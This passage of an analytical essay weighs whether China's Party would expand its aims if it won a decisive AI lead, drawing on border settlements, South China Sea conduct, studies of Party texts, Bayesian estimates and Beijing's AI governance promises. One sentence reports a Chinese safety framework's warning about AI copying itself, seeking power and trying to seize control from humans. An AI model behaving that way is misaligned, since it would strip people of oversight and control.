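His explanation begins with geography. Ethnic minorities live across more than half of China's territory, mostly in the borderlands, where the Party's control was weak. Rebels there could find shelter, weapons and sympathisers across the border. During a revolt, the Party therefore valued a neighbour's help more than a strip of mountain land. When the unrest was in China's cities, the Party wanted quiet borders and trade so that it could concentrate on staying in power.

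The timing of China's border settlements supports his argument. Nepal asked for border talks in 1956, and China put it off. Talks with Burma stalled in early 1957 because China would not accept Burma's demands. In January 1960, after the Tibetan revolt, the Politburo Standing Committee agreed to seek settlements based on "give and take". By the end of that month, China had accepted many of the Burmese demands it had rejected three years earlier. Nepal later let Chinese troops pursue Tibetan rebels on its territory. In the 1990s, Kazakhstan sent suspected separatists back to China and closed newspapers.

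Some cases do not fit the pattern of China compromising on territory when it faced trouble at home. China made no offers during the worst years of the Cultural Revolution, although Fravel points out that Mao had started that upheaval himself and that the foreign ministry had partly stopped working. In 2004 China split two disputed islands with Russia when there was no particular trouble at home. China may also have compromised to win friends against the Soviet Union or, later, the United States. Fravel replies that the offers of 1960 came before the open break with Moscow, and that most of the Central Asian deals came before Washington took much interest in the region. The two motives are harder to tell apart in 1962, when relations with Moscow were already bad.

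### A Party with nothing to fear at home

If Fravel is right that Beijing gave up land because it needed its neighbours' help in return, a secure Party might concede less. If AI let the police find every separatist in Xinjiang without Kazakhstan's help, Beijing would have much less reason to make concessions to Kazakhstan. Fravel expected in 2005 that, as the state grew stronger in its borderlands, it would have less reason to compromise with India and Bhutan, the last two land neighbours without a settlement, and India still does not have one.

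But a government with no reason to compromise may also have no reason to attack. Fravel says a government with a dispute can give way, use force or wait, and that waiting usually has the fewest drawbacks. China made no new offers from the mid-1960s until the late 1980s, and for most of that time it simply maintained its claims.

Fravel (2007), in *Power Shifts and Escalation*, adds that China used force in only six of its 23 territorial disputes. In most of those six, its rival was taking control of more of the disputed land or becoming stronger relative to China, and Chinese leaders feared they would do worse if they waited. A decisive AI advantage would remove that fear, because China could expect to do better each year it waited.

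Together, the two studies suggest that China would concede less and fight less, partly because it would not need to fight. China and India dispute about 125,000 square kilometres, and China once offered to settle for about a quarter of it. If India could not resist, the Party would probably ask for all of it, including Arunachal Pradesh, where more than a million Indians live. Neither study gives any reason to think that it would then ask for Indian territory outside the disputed area.

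The settled borders might also hold. The treaties, some hundreds of pages long, define the lines exactly, so China could not reopen a dispute without openly breaking its word. That would damage its reputation, but China might not care much about that if nobody could resist it. Fravel studied a government that always had to worry about what its opponents would do next.

### Growing stronger at sea

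China has been stronger on land than most of its neighbours since 1949, so its conduct on its land borders is weak evidence of how it behaves as its power grows. Its conduct at sea is better evidence. For decades China claimed islands it could barely reach and mostly waited, but it has since built the world's largest navy by number of ships.

In the early 2000s, scholars could make a good case that China was content with the status quo. Johnston (2003), in *Is China a Status Quo Power?*, found that some of its behaviour fitted that description. But Fravel (2015), in *Things Fall Apart*, wrote that the good relations China had built with its neighbours were deteriorating as it asserted its maritime claims.

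In 2012 Chinese ships took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef off the main Philippine island, after a stand-off with the Philippine navy. From late 2013 Chinese dredgers built about 13 square kilometres of new land on seven reefs in the Spratly Islands. China put military runways on three of them and later installed missiles, although Xi had said in 2015 that it did not intend to militarise the islands. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled that China's claim to historic rights across most of the South China Sea had no legal basis, but China rejected the ruling.

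China's pressure at Scarborough Shoal is still growing. Sato (2026), in *Occupational Risk?*, used ships' tracking signals to count Chinese coast guard patrols there in ship-days (one ship present for one day). There were 516 in 2024, 1,099 in 2025 and 933 in just the first half of 2026, a rise from an average of between one and two ships a day to about five. In June, Chinese and Philippine warships had a rare confrontation near the shoal (Zheng, 2026, *China and Philippines in rare naval stand-off near disputed Scarborough Shoal*). A month later, the Chinese coast guard used water cannon in clashes there that lasted at least two days (Wang, 2026, *Beijing and Manila trade blame over second day of Scarborough Shoal clashes*).

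China treats Vietnam, a fellow communist state, similarly. The Department of War reports that in September 2024 Chinese coast guards boarded a Vietnamese fishing boat, injured the fishermen and took their property.

China pressed its claims at sea once it was able to, so some of its earlier patience evidently came from weakness. The claims themselves changed much less. Fravel found in 2005 that nearly all of them dated from between 1949 and 1951. The main exception was the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China began to claim around 1970. Beijing has since described more of its old claims as core interests, on which it says it will not compromise. According to the Pentagon, these now include Taiwan, the South China Sea, the Senkakus and Arunachal Pradesh. This makes war over those places more likely but does not extend China's claims to new ones.

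Bhutan may be an exception. In 2020 China objected to an international grant for a wildlife sanctuary in eastern Bhutan, saying the land was disputed. Bhutan replied that the area had never come up in decades of border talks. Satellite images also show that China has built villages elsewhere along the border, on land that Bhutan claims. Bhutan has fewer than a million people and could not stop this by itself.

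### Taiwan fits both forecasts

Taiwan is the territorial claim Beijing cares about most. The Department of War believes China expects to be able to fight and win a war over the island by the end of 2027. This is a target for military capability, and Xi may not have decided to use force.

China puts daily pressure on Taiwan with aircraft, warships and coast guard patrols. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) counts 294 Chinese military flights around Taiwan in November 2026. Of these, 202 entered Taiwan's air defence identification zone, a large area where it asks aircraft to identify themselves. This was the highest monthly total of the year but 27 percent below November 2025 and 30 percent below November 2024. Taiwan also detected an average of almost eight Chinese warships a day, the most in any month of 2026.

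Fewer flights do not necessarily mean a milder policy. Early that month, China's navy and coast guard at one point had more than 100 ships in the region for unannounced exercises, according to a Taiwanese security official quoted in AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026). The official said the exercises included simulated attacks on Taiwanese cities, and compared China to a robber who points a gun at a bank teller from inside his coat pocket. A few days later, Xi urged peaceful "reunification" in a speech.

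All this is strong evidence that Taiwan would be in great danger if China gained a decisive AI advantage. But it barely helps us choose between the two forecasts of what China would do afterwards, because the Party would threaten Taiwan whether it wanted only to complete its list or meant to go on to Japan.

### Was the restraint only weakness?

In an addendum, Panickssery raises the best objection to his own argument, which is that perhaps countries simply become aggressive when they are strong enough, and China has been peaceful only because it lacked the navy to do otherwise. His example is the United States, which in 1895 had the world's largest economy but fewer than 30,000 soldiers. A European might have said then that American industry was nothing to worry about, because the army was so small and the country rarely acted outside its own continent. In 1898 the United States annexed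 Hawaii and took Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines from Spain. It later occupied Haiti and the Dominican Republic for years.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the United States had not been peaceful before 1895. It took about half of Mexico's territory in the 1840s and drove Native Americans off their land across the continent. In 1893, American marines landed in Honolulu while a group of mostly American and European businessmen overthrew Hawaii's queen. An attentive European could have predicted the American expansion of 1898. The People's Republic has taken much less land from others by force, and since taking Tibet it has seized almost no land that it did not already claim.

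China has also been rich and well armed for longer than the United States had been in 1898. It has had the world's second-largest economy since 2010, and nothing comparable to 1898 has followed. But the United States was up against Spain, a declining empire with an obsolete fleet, while China faces the United States, which has promised to defend Japan and the Philippines. If China has held back because of that promise, a decisive AI advantage would remove its reason for restraint.

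A more suspicious explanation relies on advice Deng gave after Tiananmen, when Western countries had imposed sanctions and communist governments were collapsing across Europe. He told his colleagues to stay calm, hide their capacities and bide their time. Some people read this as a plan to behave well until China was strong enough to stop. But Deng could equally have been cautious because China was isolated and needed foreign investment.

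Peaceful conduct alone cannot show whether China is content or is waiting until it is strong enough to expand, because it would keep the peace in either case. Its willingness to give up land permanently is better evidence, since a state that meant to take land later would avoid signing it away, particularly when it lost little by waiting. China signed treaties that gave up most of what it claimed in Central Asia. After Xi came to power and stopped hiding China's strength, it pushed much harder at sea but did not reopen those treaties. The "hide and bide" theory therefore explains China's conduct in the South China Sea better than its border settlement with Tajikistan.

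One reader of Panickssery's essay replied that if China had a monopoly on superintelligence and could take over the world easily and almost without risk, "obviously they would do so". The best counterexample is America's nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, when the United States neither attacked the Soviet Union nor threatened to destroy it unless it disarmed. In 1946 Washington offered to put atomic energy under international control, though on terms that Stalin rejected. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the Americans and British flew in food and coal.

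The United States did not take over the world when it alone had nuclear weapons, which disproves the idea that any country with a monopoly on a terrible weapon will use it to rule the world. But trying would have been difficult and dangerous. The Americans had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, while the Soviet army was strong enough to overrun much of western Europe. The United States had also brought most of its soldiers home, and few American voters wanted another war.

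The United States still wrote Japan's constitution, secretly funded anti-communist parties in Italy's 1948 election and acquired bases around the world. Its example suggests that a dominant power won't necessarily try to conquer the world, but not that such a power is harmless. It is also weak evidence of what the Party would do, because the American government that held back was elected.

### How much should the record change anyone's mind?

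A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether expansion was ever affordable. Suppose someone begins undecided, giving a 50 percent chance that the Party has limited aims and a 50 percent chance that it would expand when able. Call these two possibilities L and E. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives:

chance of L after seeing restraint = (0.5 × a) / (0.5 × a + 0.5 × b)

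Here a is the probability that China would have shown this much restraint if L were true, and b is the probability if E were true. a might be 0.9, because even a country with limited aims gets into some fights. If China was too weak to expand, it would usually have shown restraint even if it wanted conquest, so b might be 0.75. An observer who started at 50 percent would then put the probability of L at 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.375), or about 55 percent, a change of only five points after decades of mostly peaceful behaviour.

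Now suppose that China had good chances to expand and let them pass. A would-be conqueror would probably have taken some of them, so b might be only 0.3. The result is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75 percent.

These numbers are made up, but the method helps avoid some mistakes, such as counting every border settlement as separate evidence. If each of the 15 settlements multiplied the odds of limited aims by 0.9 / 0.75, or 1.2, the chance of limited aims would rise to about 94 percent. But the settlements came in a few bursts with similar causes. If the Party gave land to Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan because it wanted quiet in Xinjiang, those three cases are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

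Clashes at sea are weak evidence of unlimited ambition, because a China with limited aims might well press its old claims too. If a China with limited aims had an 80 percent chance of pressing its claims in the South China Sea once it had the ships, and an expansionist China had a 95 percent chance, seeing China do so would lower the probability of limited aims only from 50 percent to 46 percent. A claim to land that China had never mentioned before would lower it much more, so China's claim to a wildlife sanctuary in Bhutan is more worrying than the sanctuary's size suggests.

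### When could China have taken more?

The right value for b depends on how often China could have expanded with losses and risks it was willing to accept. Many of its famous acts of restraint are poor tests. In Vietnam in 1979, it was losing thousands of soldiers and had to worry about Vietnam's ally, the Soviet Union. In India in 1962, winter was closing the Himalayan passes behind its troops, and the United States had begun sending weapons to India.

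China had a better opportunity to take territory in Central Asia in the 1990s. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, and China claimed more than 34,000 square kilometres from three new countries that could not have fought it. Tajikistan was in a civil war. China claimed about 28,000 square kilometres of the Pamirs there, roughly a fifth of the country, but settled for about 1,000 in 2002.

Still, China had practical reasons not to expand. Russian troops were guarding Tajikistan's borders, and China was trying to recover from its isolation after Tiananmen. It also wanted the new governments to hand over Uyghur separatists. An expansionist state might well have made the same deal. If b is 0.5 for this case, the chance of limited aims rises from 50 to 64 percent.

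Mongolia may be an even better test. The Qing dynasty ruled it until 1911, and it has huge deposits of coal and copper. It has only about 3.5 million people and borders only China and Russia. The last Soviet troops left in 1992, and no country has promised to defend it, yet Beijing has not revived its old claim to the territory. Attacking Mongolia would have alarmed Russia and all of China's other neighbours, but few countries have had such a weak and valuable neighbour for so long without trying to take it over.

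China's conduct far from home is harder to judge, because it has only recently been able to send forces there. When civil war broke out in Libya in 2011, Chinese companies had billions of dollars' worth of contracts in the country. Beijing evacuated about 35,000 citizens and did not try to choose the winner, but it could not have done much more at the time. Its response to a similar war in Africa today would be more revealing.

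In all these cases China had to consider how Russia, the United States or its trading partners might respond. No Chinese government has ever been free of such worries, so a decisive AI advantage would put the Party in a situation far outside its experience. The record is only moderate evidence that the Party's aims are limited, especially towards countries whose land China does not claim. It is consistent with the Party not wanting to rule Mongolia, but also with the Party wanting more control there and never having thought it worth the trouble.

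The Philippines might be the first country to find out whether China would show restraint once it could not be resisted. A few Philippine marines live on a rusting warship that their navy ran aground on Second Thomas Shoal in 1999 to hold the reef. China could quickly remove them, but the Philippines has a defence treaty with the United States. Under both forecasts, China would take the shoal if the treaty no longer deterred it. The forecasts differ on whether China would then start telling the Philippines which foreign troops it could host and who should be its president.

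## What do the Party's own texts say it wants?

China's conduct doesn't show whether the Party has held back because it is content or because it had no choice, so scholars have also studied what its leaders write and say. There is a lot of this material because the Party has to tell its members what to think and do. David Kang, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, and two colleagues conclude from it that China's aims are limited. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, concludes that the Party plans to displace the United States as the world's leading power.

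### Counting phrases

Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, call China a status quo power, meaning one broadly content with the existing distribution of territory and influence. They studied about 12,000 articles, hundreds of Xi's speeches and the Party's policy magazine, Qiushi. Most of the material came from the People's Daily, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee. They used software to track certain phrases over time, and read many of the speeches closely in Chinese and English.

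They concentrated on three phrases:

- "Struggle" sounds warlike in English. But Chinese leaders overwhelmingly use it for domestic problems such as corruption and poverty, according to a summary of the findings published by Sinica Podcast.
- "The East is rising and the West is declining" is a favourite quotation of people who fear China. In a companion essay, *What China Doesn't Want* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025), the three scholars report that it has appeared in only 32 People's Daily articles.
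- "No intention to replace the United States" often comes soon after "the East is rising" when Xi uses that phrase, though foreign commentators tend to leave it out.

Xi mentioned the United States in 176 speeches between 2012 and 2024, and his dominant theme was cooperation. Kang and his colleagues also read 290 speeches by Xi and his foreign ministers and found no wish in any of them to be a hegemon, a state that can set the world's rules by itself.

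They conclude that China's aims are "unambiguous, enduring, and limited". The Party says openly that it cares about its borders, its sovereignty and foreign trade. Almost all of its major concerns go back at least to the 19th century. In 1895, for example, the Qing negotiator Li Hongzhang told Japan that China could not cede Taiwan, though China was forced to cede it that year. They think the list has not grown, even though China's economy expanded from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023.

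The counts are good evidence that the Party talks mostly about China's internal problems. Scobell and He (2026) similarly describe Beijing's intentions as "remarkably parochial" and see no detailed plan for world domination. But how often a government mentions a goal is a poor measure of how much it matters. In 2017 Xi told the Party Congress, which meets every five years, that by mid-century China should become "a global leader in terms of composite national strength and international influence". CSIS's *How Xi Jinping's "New Era" Should Have Ended U.S. Debate* treats this as a major new goal. One sentence hardly affects a count of 12,000 articles, but Party members across the country had to study the speech.

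It also contradicts the essay's claim that China rarely describes itself as wanting to be a global or even regional leader. But it does not show that Xi wants hegemony, since a country can lead in strength and influence without giving others orders.

The essay is also wrong to say that Xi's 2021 speech for the Party's centenary mentioned foreign policy only to oppose aggression. In the speech, Xi promised to build "a new type of international relations" and warned that foreigners who tried to bully China would collide with a "great wall of steel".

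The People's Daily is an awkward source for this question too. The Mercatus Center found that the number of articles the newspaper published each year on foreign affairs roughly halved after 2013, from more than 14,000. A phrase could therefore look more domestic just because the newspaper printed less about other countries. Although "struggle" usually refers to problems at home, China Media Project's *The Party Is Struggling* (2019) found that Xi is the first leader since the late 1970s to use "great struggle" consistently for external challenges or internal divisions.

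### Doshi's long game

For *The long game*, Doshi (2021) built a database of leaders' memoirs, official biographies and daily records of senior officials, collected from libraries, bookshops in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and Chinese shopping sites. He gives most weight to statements that commit officials to an agreed position. The most important is the Party "line", followed by the "guideline" and then the "policy". In a discussion at CFR, he said such documents are "meant to steer the ship of state". Leaders can't easily hide a strategy from the thousands of officials who have to carry it out.

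Before he accepts that China has a grand strategy, he looks for evidence of one in authoritative texts, for institutions that could coordinate it, and for behaviour that fits it.

According to Doshi, a dominant state controls others by threatening them, rewarding them or persuading them that it has a right to lead. A rising state first weakens the dominant state's control over it, which he calls blunting, then builds control over its neighbours, and finally tries to do both worldwide. He argues that China moved from one strategy to the next when its leaders changed their view of American power.

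| Strategy | What changed Beijing's view of America | Party guidance | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunting, 1989–2008 | Tiananmen, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse made it look more threatening | "Hide capabilities and bide time" | Bought submarines, mines and missiles to keep the US Navy away; joined regional bodies and stalled them |
| Building in Asia, 2008–2016 | The financial crisis made it look weaker | "Actively accomplish something" | Built aircraft carriers; founded a development bank; began the Belt and Road, a programme of foreign infrastructure |
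| Global expansion, since 2016 | Brexit, Trump's election and later the pandemic suggested Western decline | "Great changes unseen in a century" | Sought more influence over global institutions, leadership in technology and a military with worldwide reach |

Doshi shows that Party leaders explicitly linked their caution to the "international balance of forces" and revised the guidance when they thought the balance had shifted. This is better evidence for the "hide and bide" theory than Deng's advice alone. If China's restraint depends on the balance of power, a decisive AI advantage might end it.

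Doshi's account of the Party's current strategy relies heavily on the phrase "great changes unseen in a century", whose history he traces in *Featured Excerpt from The Long Game* (2021). Yuan Peng, a scholar at a Ministry of State Security think tank, used it in 2009 to describe how the financial crisis had damaged American hegemony. Officials rarely repeated it until 2017. Late that year, Xi told China's ambassadors that the world was undergoing such changes and that China would "increasingly approach the center of the world stage". *Profound Changes Unseen in a Century* (Fassler, 2025) also treats the phrase as the Party's official assessment of world trends.

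Doshi's most explicit quotations come from state media and researchers, not Xi. In 2017 the state news agency, Xinhua, wrote that by 2050 China would "re-ascend to the top of the world". Zhang Yunling, a scholar who sometimes advises the foreign ministry, expected China to rank first in overall strength by then. Ren Jingjing, a researcher writing for the central government, thought China's military spending might exceed America's. These are forecasts of China's strength, and a country with four times America's population could have the world's largest economy and military budget without ruling anyone else.

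Doshi says Xi is often oblique about American decline, so Doshi sometimes has to supply the meaning. When Yang Jiechi, one of China's top diplomats, wrote in January 2017 about political changes in "some countries", Doshi added in brackets that Yang meant Britain and the United States. Doshi is probably right, because Britain had just voted to leave the European Union and Trump was about to take office. But an argument that needs many such additions is less certain than one based on plain statements.

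Even in Doshi's account, the Party does not want to govern the world. He thinks a fully developed Chinese order might include unification with Taiwan, the end of America's alliances in Asia, the withdrawal of American troops from Japan and South Korea, and "deference" from China's neighbours. Further away, China would have "partial hegemony" over much of the developing world, which might later spread to richer countries. These aims go well beyond a short list of territorial claims, but under such an order a country like Australia or Brazil could lose some of its freedom in foreign policy and still choose its own government.

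Friedman (2026) suggests in *How Far Do Beijing's Ambitions Reach?* that China wants to be "first among equals", with more influence than any other country but without the burdens of running a world order. This intermediate aim fits the texts better than either pure contentment or a plan for hegemony, because it is consistent with both Xi's promise not to replace the United States and his goal of making China a global leader.

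Doshi's theory implies that winning a decisive AI race would make Chinese leaders more ambitious. He argues that their ambitions grow when America looks weaker, and losing that race would make America look far weaker than the 2008 crisis did. Kang would expect China's aims to stay the same, because those aims barely changed while its economy grew about fourteenfold.

### The letters to *International Security*

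In its Summer 2026 issue, the journal that had published Kang's article printed four letters about it, including one by Doshi, under the title *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), together with a reply. Minran Liu, a lecturer at the University of Queensland, summarises the criticism in Pearls and Irritations' *We want to know what China wants*. According to Liu, the critics say that Kang and his colleagues cherry-pick their evidence, and that this makes it easy to mistake an absence of evidence for evidence of absence.

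The 2017 Congress speech supports that criticism. But Liu points out that people who fear China can make the same mistake. If they treat China's military spending, its anger at American deployments and even its fear of containment as signs of ambition, it is hard to see what could change their minds. He also warns against treating different aims as degrees of one threat. Australia would need to respond differently to a China that wanted to dominate East Asia than to one that wanted to invade Australia.

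In another letter, Andrea Ghiselli, of the research project ChinaMed, and Todd Hall, of Oxford University, object that counting references to "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing usually uses when it criticizes America. In its 2019 white paper on China and the world, for example, the government complained about a "Cold War mentality" of encirclement and about "some Western countries", and most Chinese officials would know that it mainly meant the United States. When Xi accused the United States by name in March 2023 of leading a campaign to contain China, foreign newspapers reported it as a departure from his usual practice.

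This is a serious problem for the finding about the 176 speeches, because Kang and his colleagues selected speeches that mentioned the United States. If Xi names the country when he is being friendly and uses a euphemism when he is not, the sample will make him look friendlier than he is. The problem matters less for the 290 speeches, which they read closely. The difficulty with those is that Chinese leaders use "hegemony" as an accusation against other countries or as something that China promises never to seek, so even a leader who wanted it would call it something else.

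Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, objects more simply that the data show what China says it wants, not what it actually wants. Kang and his colleagues had conceded in their article that nobody can know whether the stated goals are "empty rhetoric", but argued that the words still show what China wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones replies that this may differ from what China's leaders believe.

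Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou, of the Swedish Defence University, wrote the remaining letter. The exchange includes an objection that would apply even if Beijing's goals had never changed. As China has grown stronger, its forces have become more active and its leaders more willing to take risks, as clashes with its neighbours show. A war over Taiwan or any of China's other disputes would also do great damage far beyond the disputed area. Denny Roy, of the East-West Center in Honolulu, argues in Asia Times that China's claims have hardly grown because they were already vast, and that the real change is that Xi enforces them more aggressively.

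China's record at Scarborough Shoal supports this objection, so "limited" aims are much less reassuring to the Philippines or Taiwan. But the objection is about how hard China presses its existing claims, not whether it would give orders to countries where it claims no land.

### Do the Party's words bind it?

Kang and his colleagues point out that the Party teaches its peaceful message to Chinese schoolchildren as well as to foreigners. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter article defending their work, argues that this constrains the leaders somewhat whether or not they mean what they say, because a leader who has told 1.4 billion people that China never seeks hegemony would suffer politically for visibly seeking it.

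The Party has survived larger reversals. In the early 1950s it taught people to look up to the Soviet Union as an elder brother, but by 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops were shooting at each other. It denounced American imperialism for two decades before Mao received President Nixon in Beijing in 1972. These changes shocked some Chinese people, but neither threatened the Party's rule. A Party that could detect and stop every protest would have even less to fear from disappointing the public.

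The Party may not need to contradict its own statements to attack or coerce another country. China officially calls both its 1962 war with India and its 1979 invasion of Vietnam counter-attacks in self-defence. A leader who wanted to coerce the Philippines could say he was protecting China's fishermen.

Domestic propaganda probably makes it harder for the Party's leaders to retreat over Taiwan but does little to prevent expansion elsewhere. Every schoolchild learns that Taiwan is Chinese, so rivals could accuse a leader who gave it up of betraying the nation. Few people at home would make the same accusation if he gained more influence abroad than he had promised.

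A reader of the Pekingnology article objected that Beijing would use much the same official language whether or not it wanted hegemony, since rising powers rarely announce such plans. Imperial Japan, for example, said it was freeing Asia from Western rule and creating a "co-prosperity sphere". In November 1938 Hitler told German newspaper editors in private that circumstances had forced him to talk almost entirely about peace for years. He worried that Germans had started to believe it, and he wanted the press to prepare them for war. Peace propaganda had made his plans harder to carry out, which fits Pekingnology's argument, but he still invaded Poland less than ten months later.

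However, some governments do announce enormous ambitions. Hitler wrote in the 1920s that Germany should take land in the east, and the Soviet-led Communist International openly called for world revolution. The Chinese Communist Party also used to announce such goals. In 1965, when China was arming foreign guerrillas, defence minister Lin Biao compared Asia, Africa and Latin America to a countryside that would surround the "cities" of North America and Western Europe. Because the Party was once open about these goals, its silence about them today is weak evidence that it has dropped them.

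Suppose a Party with limited aims would deny seeking hegemony 95 percent of the time, and one with secret global ambitions would do so 80 percent of the time. A reader who began by thinking the two equally likely, and then saw a denial, should put the chance of limited aims at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54 percent. Repeating the denial in thousands of articles would add very little evidence, because the newspaper follows the same instructions each time.

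### What the Party wants AI for

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's leading AI power by 2030. Most of it concerned research and economic growth. Four of its six main tasks covered science, industry, infrastructure and large research projects. Its target for 2030 was a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time).

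Another task was to create a "smart society", which included better hospitals and schools but also policing. The State Council expected AI to detect changes in how groups of people were thinking and to play an "irreplaceable" role in maintaining social stability. The remaining task was to share AI between civilians and the armed forces. The Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* (2025) notes that this included using AI for military decisions, war games and equipment.

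The State Council also wanted a "first mover advantage" in AI. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) takes this to imply an ever-widening gap between China and less capable countries, because AI might be able to build better versions of itself. If the drafters meant that, they were already thinking about something close to a decisive advantage. But governments use the same phrase about electric cars and solar panels, and the target of a trillion-yuan industry suggests the drafters had ordinary commercial competition in mind.

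Xi set similar priorities at a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025. He called AI a "strategic technology" leading a new scientific and industrial revolution, and told officials to make China self-reliant in it and concentrate on applications. He also described the risks as unprecedented and said AI must remain under control.

Four months later, the State Council set out the AI+ Initiative in detail, with plans for science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It wanted AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 90 percent penetration by 2030. Most of the initiative concerned growth and public services, and the international section repeated the kind of offer Beijing had made in its Global AI Governance Initiative. The government section included public security. In an article summarised by the Jamestown Foundation, Alex Colville argues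 that Beijing also sees AI+ as a way to modernise its system for preventing unrest.

The newest plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, continues in this direction. In their proposals for it, Party leaders called for combining AI with industry, culture, welfare and "social governance", and for seizing the "commanding heights" of its industrial use. Perry World House's *The Defensive Aggressor* identifies the plan's priorities as innovation, economic resilience and steady development, and describes them as long-standing ways to protect China's core interests. The Jamestown Foundation reports that the March 2026 draft also described competition between great powers as "more complex and intense".

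The Party is still interested in AI weapons, even though AI+ has no military section. In 2022 Xi told the Party Congress to speed up the development of unmanned and "intelligent" combat forces. Chinese researchers have adapted Meta's Llama model for military intelligence work, and in 2018 an AI commander reportedly beat human players six to two in a war-gaming contest. The Party discusses military AI in other documents, many of them secret. It could do the same with any plans for using AI against other countries, so the absence of such plans from economic policy papers is weak evidence that none exist.

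The Party's interest in growth is also tied to its interest in power. The 2019 white paper says that Western countries have dominated world politics and the economy since the first industrial revolution. Doshi (2025), in *Examining Policies to Counter China*, told Congress that Beijing believes another such revolution has begun and "aims to win it". When Xi calls AI the technology leading an industrial revolution, he is probably thinking about China's rank in the world as well as productivity. These statements suggest that the Party wants China to lead, which is different from wanting to rule.

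None of the Chinese plans from 2017 to 2025 sets superintelligence as a goal. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to pay attention to developing what English-language reports usually called artificial general intelligence. But Hannas and colleagues found that Chinese writers use the Chinese term for any broadly capable AI, which may be weaker than, comparable to or stronger than a human. The clearest official discussion of something like superintelligence is a warning in a safety framework from September 2024, in which a state standards committee listed the danger of AI copying itself, seeking power and "attempting to seize control from humans".

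Chinese officials have publicly described very powerful AI as something to keep under control rather than as a way to control other countries. Their views could change quickly if a Chinese lab built it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Party took about a year to revise the foreign policy guidance it had followed for almost two decades.

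## How much are Beijing's promises worth as evidence?

Beijing has told other governments that it will respect their sovereignty, share AI technology and keep it under human control. These promises are weak evidence of what it would do with a decisive AI advantage, because it gives up almost nothing by making them and nobody could enforce them once it had that advantage. Its older promises are more useful, since enough time has passed to see which ones it kept.

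### What Beijing has promised about AI

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains the fullest list of promises. Xi announced it that October at a Belt and Road forum. Most of its sentences begin with phrases such as "we should" or "we oppose". It is not a treaty, and it has no procedure for deciding whether anyone has broken it.

The clause on sovereignty is the most relevant to the fear that China would control other governments. Under it, countries that supply AI abroad should respect their customers' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws". Beijing also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". If China kept to this, it could not use AI to choose Australia's ministers. But the clause does not protect Taiwan, which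 Beijing does not consider another country. It also protects governments rather than people, so Beijing could keep to it while a foreign president used Chinese software to find dissidents.

On monopoly, Beijing says that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It calls for sharing AI under open-source terms and opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. This clause is clearly aimed at Washington's export controls on chips. China has since used export licences for rare earths and magnets to pressure its own customers, which fits badly with the spirit of the clause.

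In the clause on human control, Beijing asks AI developers to ensure that the technology "always remains under human control", but it does not specify which humans, so the Party could use obedient AI to rule the world without breaking this promise. On military AI, Beijing asks only that countries, especially major ones, be "prudent and responsible", and it names no weapon that they should give up.

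Outsiders can already check one promise against China's conduct at home. Beijing says developers should avoid discrimination based on ethnicity or belief when they collect data and design algorithms. But the police platform in Xinjiang recorded people's religious practice and treated enthusiasm for a mosque as suspicious. Beijing made the promise several years after building that platform and has never admitted that the two conflict.

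### From the initiative to an organisation in Shanghai

In July 2025 Beijing followed the initiative with a 13-point plan, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). It is mostly about data centres, electricity, technical standards and training for poorer countries. It still includes respect for sovereignty and a general aim of keeping AI safe and controllable, but it omits the initiative's language against interference and monopolies and its clause on military AI.

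The omission probably reflects the type of document more than a change of policy. An action plan is about projects, and Xi still makes the older points. At the White House in September 2026, he urged that AI stay "under human control" while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Still, Beijing could drop its most relevant promises from a major text without having to explain why, which suggests that they don't bind it much.

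At the conference that published the plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members a few weeks later, mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America. By November there were 38. That month China's legislature became the first to approve the agreement, but the organisation was not yet fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

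WAICO is a real treaty, so it could have turned the promises of 2023 into obligations. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, describes its terms:

- It covers only civilian AI.
- Its functions include training, matching suppliers with customers, and coordinating technical standards.
- It comes into force once three countries have ratified it, and a member can leave on a year's notice.
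- Its council tries to decide by consensus, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

China therefore has no formal veto, which is a small concession from the country that proposed the organisation and hosts it. But none of the functions Magliveras lists would let other members inspect a Chinese laboratory, limit what China builds or punish it for misusing AI. Even if they did, China could leave with a year's notice.

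In 2023 Beijing also supported talks "within the United Nations framework" on an institution to govern AI, and in 2025 it wanted the UN to be the "main channel". WAICO is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026). Beijing can reply that it never promised to work only through the UN. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative.

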